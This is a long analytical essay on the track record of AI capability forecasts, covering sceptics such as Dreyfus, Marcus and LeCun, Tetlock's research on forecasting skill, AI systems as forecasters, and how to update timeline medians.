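| Rote learning, word-for-word translation | Can do it | Already done by 1965 |
| Noughts and crosses, draughts, simple logic | Can do it | Came true |
| Chess, go, proofs in difficult mathematics | Only to a small extent | Beat champions at chess in 1997 and go in 2016; proved major theorems in 2026 |
| Full translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Cannot do it | Succeeded in the 2010s and 2020s |

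This was an excellent criticism of the methods of the day. Programmers spent decades trying to capture everyday language in hand-written rules and never succeeded. The systems that finally handled it learned from examples, without anyone giving them a list of relevant facts.

But Dreyfus also concluded, wrongly, that significant progress in the last two rows would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks fit the description he quoted from Claude Shannon, of a computer that works with patterns and vague similarities, yet they run on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus came close to seeing how this was possible in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he accepts that a digital machine can simulate an analogue one if a precise mathematical function describes what the analogue machine does.

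The best contemporary objection to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is mostly an angry list of Dreyfus's technical errors, but it also points out that he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Hans Moravec later based his forecasts on that question.

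### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus did not declare that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, according to Martin and Williams (2025) in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*. That prediction comes from a popular story in which he then lost to a computer himself. Dreyfus had only reported that one program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and had written, in the present tense, that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

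In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against MIT's program Mac Hack, which won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

The game itself is weak evidence because Dreyfus was "simply a beginner", according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach. Mac Hack's tournament results against club players are much better evidence, and they show that a statement that was fair in 1965 was out of date within two years.

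Papert saw a problem with the present-tense defence, because Dreyfus had also written that the boundary of what computers could do "is near". If Mac Hack was a significant advance, the boundary had not been near. If it wasn't, the boundary lay beyond the chess that most people play, and researchers were not deluded to aim for ordinary human ability.

The day after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Dreyfus said on television that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find support for this in the 1965 paper's claim that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules. But the same paper lists chess as an "uncomputable" game, and Dreyfus thought experts' judgement could never become rules for a program. He had overlooked that a program could benefit from experts' judgement without anybody putting it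 into rules, as Deep Blue did with its 700,000 stored grandmaster games.

Dreyfus was therefore right that a computer would not become chess champion by Simon's ten-year deadline, but wrong about what digital computers could do in practice. He also suggested that a player who could call on a machine to count out moves would be "a formidable opponent". That came true when teams of people and computers won strong tournaments in the 2000s.

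### Lighthill's twenty-five years

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Most of his report is criticism of past work, but in one part he predicts the next 25 years. He expected industrial automation to merge with engineering, and computer models of the brain to merge with psychology and neuroscience. He thought the work meant to connect the two, especially on general-purpose robots, would fade away.

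By 1998 AI had split into specialisms such as vision and speech, and no general-purpose robot existed. But researchers had not given up on building one, so the forecast was about half right. It may also have been partly self-fulfilling in Britain, where funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

### Marcus's two lists

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, has done more than most sceptics to make his views testable. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five tasks he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Other sceptics raised the stake to $500,000, and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge in *Fortune*, but Musk never accepted. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single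 system must do all three. This condition suits a test of generality, but it came two years after the offer and made the bet harder for Musk to win.

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. A task counts if a panel of judges decides that AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it.

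No panel has ruled on any of the tasks yet, so the last column here is a judgement.

| Task | List | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a new novel | Both | Probably feasible |
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Both | Probably feasible |
| Turn published proofs into a form computers can check | Both | Probably feasible |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Both | Doubtful |
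| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | Not feasible |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | Probably feasible |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2024 | Partly |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | 2024 | Arguable |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | 2024 | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | 2024 | No known case |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | No known case |

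The evidence is strongest for proofs, because AI formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, but the bet's test requires success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can learn small unfamiliar games quickly, but commercial video games are longer and more varied. The coding task is doubtful mainly because the bet requires AI to do it "reliably". In May 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours 80% of the time, and 10,000 lines would take a programmer weeks.

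If Musk had accepted the 2022 bet, Marcus would probably lose it, since three of the five tasks already look feasible and three years remain. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% forecast on the related question of whether AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030.

Marcus is in a much better position against Brundage. If AI can't write the prize-calibre books or screenplays, Brundage wins only if it does all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. A great proof might not satisfy the judges, because under the bet's wording the discovery must also shift a paradigm. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, which makes sense as a wager only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. If Brundage loses, a 91% forecast will have a Brier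 score of 0.83.

Marcus also made a shorter-range forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He was probably right, though nobody seems to have tested one system on all ten.

### LeCun on language models

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this. Language models were answering such questions correctly by early 2023, about a year later, so he was wrong about what they could answer, though one can still argue that they don't grasp the physics as a child does.

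His more general argument was mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

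The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes turned out to be false. Reasoning models often detect a mistake and go back to fix it, and they could hardly finish tasks lasting hours if they didn't. The argument still helps explain why agents remain less reliable on long tasks than on short ones.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. That prediction is open until 2030. Nearly two years later, the leading systems are still built around such models.

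### Schmidt, Marcus and mathematics

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt forecast the coming advance in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Todd gives no probability or deadline for the forecast, so we can't calculate a Brier score, but Schmidt was clearly closer to the truth.

For most of the next year, Marcus's view seemed reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August, and *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described the backlash as validating what Marcus had said for years. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some AI results were comparable to those in professional journals, but that none was a "world-beating breakthrough".

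The breakthroughs began the next month, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that verification took less than a day. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, fourteen months after Schmidt's forecast.

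Some sceptics now make a narrower claim. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued in August that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", while accepting that their results were stunning. Mathematicians also choose problems and build theories, so the proofs alone don't settle whether models are as capable. Marcus objects that success on problems whose answers are easy to verify needn't carry over to anything else. That is a fair warning about other fields, but it doesn't defend the "pure fantasy" claim, which was about mathematics.

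### Where the sceptics were right

In his letter to Musk, Marcus also "absolutely" guaranteed that Tesla would not ship cars in 2022 or 2023 that could drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions, and he was right. People who doubted Musk's predictions that superhuman AI would arrive in 2025 were also right.

Sceptics also did well at predicting the progress of agents. In late 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said this would be the decade of agents rather than the "year of agents", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He found programming agents extremely impressive but thought agents would need several more advances in training methods to work properly. Agents have improved quickly since then but still fail many tests of routine office work.

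Most sceptics correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, though some relied on poor evidence. Marcus cited an MIT study as finding that 95% of companies that tried AI pilots got little or no return. Understanding AI points out that the 95% referred to custom-built business tools, while 40% of pilots of general-purpose models like ChatGPT led to successful use.

The newsletter offers a better reason to expect slow effects, drawn from the economist Paul David. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven shaft. If companies have to reorganise similarly to use AI, the economic effects could lag well behind the technology. Someone could therefore be right about GDP for years while being badly wrong about what the models can do.

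### Why these predictions are hard to score

The most common problem with these predictions is that they lack a date. Dreyfus said AI was near a boundary but never said how long that boundary would hold. In 1966, *The New Yorker* summarised his view on whether a computer would become chess champion as "computers can't, and won't". Readers couldn't tell whether this meant by Simon's deadline of 1967, which proved right, or ever, which proved wrong.

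Predictions that use words like "understand" are also hard to judge. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple questions that defeated the language model GPT-2. For example, when given a sentence about adding one trophy to two others, it completed the sentence with a total of five. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, larger models tend to pass the old tests, and objectors then find slightly harder ones that supposedly require true intelligence. Looking for new weaknesses is a sensible way to study a model, but if no possible set of answers would count as understanding, then "AI will not understand" is not a prediction about what AI will do.

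Other claims apply to only one kind of system, and the systems change. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning would need many additional techniques, and that seven years might not be enough to invent them and put them into products. Today's models use deep learning, but many also run programs, search the web and send proofs to a checker. Marcus can say this supports his view that deep learning needed additional techniques, though his opponents can reply that they arrived much faster than he expected. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Their view will be hard to score even if AGI arrives soon, because people will disagree about whether the approaches of 2025 produced it.

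### Were "not soon" forecasts better calibrated?

Too few sceptics gave probabilities to measure their calibration, but their forecasts can be compared with the optimists' in each period. Between 1950 and 1975, sceptics who predicted "not soon" were clearly more accurate, since a forecast that machines would not match people at all intellectual work within twenty years would have been right whenever it was made. Sceptics who said that digital computers could never do it now look much less reliable. Michie's respondents, half of whom expected a wait of fifty years or more, did better than either Simon or Dreyfus.

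Predictions that human-level AI would not arrive soon were also correct for the rest of the 20th century, when AI researchers who published dates mostly expected it by the 1980s or 1990s. Predictions from the 2010s had a mixed record, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected language abilities too late and robots too soon.

Since about 2022, predictions that AI would not soon pass hard tests have done badly, while predictions that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, or that the economy would carry on much as before, have done well. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one of several events would happen before 2026. The events included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion, and both happened. In February 2025, traders on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay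 win their bet on longer AI timelines* already gave the pair only an 8% chance of winning.

A forecast that is slightly too early can score better than one that is too cautious. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, which is better than the 0.86 for Todd's 7% chance by the end of 2027. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the deadlines differ, but McLau was less than a year too early.

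Sceptics can also build up a good record easily. Suppose somebody had said every year from 1957 to 2026, with 99% confidence, that human-level AI would not arrive in the following year. Even if the last of those seventy forecasts turned out to be wrong, 98.6% of them would be right, which is almost perfect calibration. But the forecasts would have given no warning, because the forecaster would have put the chance of human-level AI at 1% every year, including the last.

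## What distinguishes more accurate forecasters

Anyone can build a good record by saying "not yet" every year, so researchers test forecasting skill by giving many people the same questions and comparing their answers with simple rules, such as always predicting no change. Much of this work is by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and most of it covers forecasts about politics and economics over a few months or years. It has identified several traits that correlate with accuracy, though not all of them have helped people predict AI.

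### One big theory or many

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over nearly twenty years. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but extra years of experience made no difference to their accuracy.

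Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say the book showed that experts struggled to beat both specialists from other fields and a rule that assumed events would happen about as often as before. They reject the common summary that it showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

How the experts thought mattered more than what they knew. Tetlock borrowed two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, using "hedgehogs" for experts who explain most things with one big theory and "foxes" for those who draw on many ideas and are quicker to admit doubt. The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs but less accurate than statistical models. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence.

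Luu reached a similar conclusion about the futurists on Wikipedia's list before reading other people's research on prediction methods. Those with poor records applied one or two big ideas, such as Moore's law or quantum mechanics, to every subject, and rarely examined their mistakes. In 2001, for example, Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual annual rise was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration.

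AI is an awkward case for the theory that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. The AI forecasts of Kurzweil, Shane Legg and Daniel Kokotajlo have all looked good recently, and Kurzweil and Legg spent decades applying one big idea, that more computing power would bring more intelligence. But a hedgehog whose theory happens to be right will foresee a big change before the foxes do. Other researchers were just as devoted to hand-written rules, and hardly anyone now quotes their dates. Kurzweil's record also fits the theory, because the idea that worked well for his AI forecasts failed badly when he applied it to lifespans.

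### Practice, teams and averages

From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament with questions like whether a country would enter a recession within a year. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won easily. The project could randomly assign volunteers to different conditions, so it could test what caused accuracy as well as what correlated with it.

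About an hour of training in probability and common mistakes improved accuracy by roughly 10%, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). Volunteers in teams did better than those working alone. Each year the project picked out roughly the top 2% as superforecasters and grouped them into teams. Most stayed near the top the following year, so they had not just been lucky. The best forecasters revised their probabilities often, usually by small amounts.

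Combining forecasts also helped. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, a quarter less error. The project usually used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the ratio is more reliable than the scores themselves. According to Long Now's summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock, the project gave extra weight to the best individuals when averaging forecasts, then applied "extremizing", which means pushing the average further from 50%.

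Extremizing, which moves an average forecast further from 50%, can improve accuracy when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that favours an event by 2 to 1. Each will forecast 67%, so their average will also be 67%. But together the three clues favour the event by 8 to 1, so the right forecast is 89%. If all three had found the same clue, 67% would have been right and extremizing would have made the forecast worse. People who predict AI mostly read the same benchmark results and talk to one another, so their agreement is closer to the case where everyone found the same clue.

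All this evidence comes from short-range questions. Most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few longer-range questions that he could score by 2022. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject.

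| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the next 25 years | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 | 9 |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The nuclear experts were clearly more accurate than the others. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Of their forecasts above 50%, 23% turned out wrong, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just predicting change more often. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, found that their lead grew with the length of the forecast. On borders, by contrast, expertise made no difference, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast with time.

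This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead, but it is limited. The five nuclear changes involved only three countries, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. They also deliberately chose things that change slowly. AI benchmarks change fast, and forecasters can't compare countries that have human-level AI with countries that don't to learn what comes before it.

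The study also shows how a rare event could reverse a ranking of forecasters. The nuclear experts gave a nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better on that subject, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The arrival of human-level AI could have the same effect on a ranking.

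Many participants also handled long periods badly. If an event has a constant 10% chance every five years, it has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9^5). Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than this formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Muehlhauser looked for larger collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but learned little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check than a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by the same year (it reached about 370). Hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. He found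 no sign that the organisers of even the most famous forecasting exercises had gone back to check the results.

Richard Albright (2002) checked the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Judges thought about 45% of the forecasts were accurate overall, but around 80% of those about computers and communications were. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read "very likely" as 90 to 95%. If each forecast is given a 90% probability, their Brier score is 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

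Fye and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts by method and by how far ahead they looked. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than expert opinion. But expert forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, so experts were better than trends at predicting whether something would happen, though worse at predicting when. Similarly, the founders of AI correctly predicted that a computer would become chess champion but were thirty years off on the date.

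Fye and colleagues also reported that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser isn't convinced by their definition of a random guess. He commissioned a follow-up from team member Carie Mullins and found its results hard to learn from as well. By contrast, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high, especially for technologies that gather and process information. That agrees with Albright's finding about computers, though all of these collections leave out forecasts that nobody wrote down.

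### Seven per cent or forty-four

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes a more favourable view than Luu. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research to check predictions by three science fiction writers. The researchers collected about a third of the writers' non-fiction and scored predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Right, leaving out unclear | Right, of all |
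|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Leech and Yagudin usually assumed the average delay of the same writer's dated predictions.

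Luu scored Michio Kaku at 3%, Kurzweil at 7% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Luu's subjects are famous as futurists, a job that rewards startling claims, while Karnofsky chose writers famous for their stories. Differences in grading may explain as much of the gap between the two reviews as this difference in subjects. Stuart Armstrong's volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions true or weakly true, six times Luu's figure and about as far above it as Asimov's score in Karnofsky's review. Armstrong and Luu graded different lists of predictions, but it would still be unwise to conclude from these reviews that novelists predict better than futurists.

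Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and a 44% hit rate on predictions that weren't obvious suggests that it isn't. He had some stake in the answer, since he was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Luu asks whether to rely on a particular forecaster, and 44% is too low for that.

Luu also looked at people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw much of how the internet would develop. Luu attributes their success to deep knowledge of the subject and harsh criticism of their own mistakes. But he picked these people from memory because they had done well, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. Another of his examples, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23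 of his settled bets, largely by betting against rash claims. As Luu points out, someone using that method will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain.

### The same traits in the AI record

Every one of these traits has gone with both good and bad predictions about AI.

| Trait | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Experts on benchmarks, compared with superforecasters | Simon and Newell in 1957; AI researchers on mathematics in 2024 |
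| Forecasting skill | Superforecasters on when AI would match them | Superforecasters on benchmarks |
| Explicit trend model | Moravec on cheap hardware; Cotra on the largest training run | Kurzweil's computer for 2019; Cotra on algorithms |
| Numerical probabilities | McLau's 60% for a Millennium problem in 2025, less than a year early | Todd's 7% for the same feat by the end of 2027 |
| Readiness to revise | Todd, after correcting his errors in 2025 | Metaculus forecasters, who had moved weak AGI back to 2047 by late 2021 |

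Simon and Newell knew as much about AI as anyone alive and their predictions were still wrong, so knowledge of the subject can't be enough. In the 2020s, following the latest results closely seems to have helped. Of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, 73% said they had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Both combine knowledge of AI with practice at forecasting, though two examples are weak evidence.

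An explicit trend mainly helps forecasters who understand what causes it. Luu remembers that around 2000, chip engineers widely expected the fastest improvements in computer performance to end soon, and that even undergraduate classes covered the reasons. Kurzweil, by contrast, looked at the shape of the curve and predicted that growth would speed up. Cotra's model was better reasoned but still went wrong where she had done the least research.

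Stating a probability preserves information, though it doesn't make a forecast right. Rounding the Good Judgment Project's forecasts to a few broad categories, like those intelligence analysts use, made them less accurate. Forecasters who give numbers can also find out how wrong they were, which is how Todd came to change his methods.

It is harder to judge whether frequent revision makes forecasters more accurate. Kokotajlo moved his date for an Automated Coder by about two years between January and August 2026, while Legg has barely changed his date since 2009, and both forecasts still look reasonable. In the tournament, frequent revision may partly have been a sign of effort, since people who kept checking the news had more reasons to change their answers.

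### Why superforecasters fell behind on AI

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the results AI achieved on four tests. Jacob Steinhardt saw a similar pattern in the second year of his benchmark forecasts, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved but superforecasters' were still too low.

The most likely reason is the base rate they started from. On most short political questions, it is safe to assume that little will change, such as who is in office or where a border lies. On AI benchmarks, the usual outcome is a new record, often by a wide margin. The huge jump on the MATH benchmark in the first year of Steinhardt's contest was a recent example. Superforecasters can start from this base rate instead, but only if they know the field well enough to be aware of it.

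Some of the experts' lead over superforecasters on AI may just reflect the usual optimism of specialists, in a field where the optimists happened to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also covers climate technology. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, but in climate technology even the superforecasters expected too much. Superforecasters thought green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts thought $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

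The evidence is too weak to rank groups of forecasters with confidence. Across all 38 settled questions, the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between groups.

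Even the four AI results are weaker evidence than they seem, because better language models drove all four. If they count as a single test, the typical ratio in the experts' favour is only about 3 to 1. A reader who began with no preference should be about 74% confident that the experts are the better guide to AI benchmarks, which is a reason to lean towards them but not to ignore the superforecasters.

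Tournament participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

Accuracy on the settled questions doesn't help much with longer-range ones either. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The more accurate participants held much the same range of views as everyone else, so listening only to them would hardly change the estimate of that risk, though short-range skill may still be useful in other ways.

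### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now about as good as skilled people at short-range forecasting. The usual human standard comes from *ForecastBench* (2024), for which 39 superforecasters spent nine days on questions drawn from a set of 200, working first alone and then in groups. Each question received about eight forecasts on average. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from this standard, including the leading one, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41).

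Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that some of these systems may be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, whereas Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten it. The objection is serious because a system that copies the market needs people to set the price first. The company's complaint that the superforecasters in the benchmark worked "largely alone" is less fair, since they could discuss the questions for about half the time.

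Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by recruiting professional forecasters for each new contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, so averaging doesn't make a group accurate when most of its members forecast poorly.

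The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, shows the same trend. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in the spring contest and an AI came third. AI systems took the top two places in the next one, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

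These results don't show that AI systems can predict twenty years ahead. The questions in these contests resolve within weeks or months, and today's systems haven't existed long enough to have a long-range record. Researchers can't easily create one by testing models on old questions, because recent training data already includes the outcomes. Reading thousands of news reports quickly also helps more in predicting next month's interest rate than in predicting the state of technology in 2045.

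Long-range forecasts often depend on conditions, such as whether governments restrict the training of large models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study conditional forecasting, because researchers can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed.

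Like human forecasters, the AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI's model produced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

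## How much weight a date deserves

No group of forecasters, human or machine, has a good enough record on AI for readers to take its dates on trust. But readers can learn a lot from a new date by working out what it refers to, how sure the forecaster is, and what evidence supports it.

### How to read a new date

In September 2026 Elon Musk said that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. Readers can't judge this prediction without knowing what "every field" covers. It might include plumbing, or it might mean only desk work, and machines could master one decades before the other.

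A date also deserves more weight if it comes with a probability distribution. "At the latest" suggests that Musk is almost certain about 2028, but he gave no probability for either year, so nobody can work out his median.

A date's weight also depends on how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Musk has missed two deadlines. His two latest dates are each a year later than the ones he gave in January, so the wait for the earlier one has grown from 11 months to 15. *AI 2027* has a better record. By its team's own August grades, progress ran at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, so a predicted year took between 13 and 17 months.

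A forecaster's incentives also affect how much weight a date deserves. Musk runs an AI company and would probably give an early date whether or not he had good evidence for it. It also helps to check whether methods that use different evidence give similar dates.

### What waiting does to a median

Forecasts also need updating as time passes. For example, respondents to the survey in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, were asked in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. They gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Such machines probably don't exist yet, although Müller and Bostrom admit that they should have said what "most" meant.

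If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, it increases by 40 points in the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, or 2.2 points a year, and reaches 18.9% by the end of 2026. Since the event hasn't happened, that part of the forecast can be ruled out, which leaves 81.1 points. The new median is the year when the original curve has risen by half of that, to 59.4%. The curve rises by only 1.14 points a year after 2040, so the new median is about 2048.

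A respondent who had never changed their mind would therefore have to make their median eight years later. If the machines still hadn't arrived by the end of 2040, the median would move to 2062. So a later date doesn't always mean that a forecaster has changed their mind, and it can come with more uncertainty. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if progress looked slow, its forecasters might become less confident, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

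The calculation is crude because each of the three dates is the median of a different set of answers, not a point on one person's curve, and the dates leave out the 28 people who answered "never" to the 90% question. The sample also leans towards optimists. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference. For the most cited AI authors, the same calculation moves the median from 2050 to about 2053.

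Human-level AI has not arrived since 2013, which moves the median date later. On that evidence alone, the chance that it arrives by 2040 is 38%. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, nearly three decades before the date surveyed researchers had given, and that moves the median earlier. How much earlier depends on how much more likely such fast progress was if human-level AI arrives by 2040 than if it arrives later.

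| Fast progress is … if the machines arrive by 2040 | Chance by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No more likely | 38% | 2048 |
| 1.6 times as likely | 50% | 2040 |
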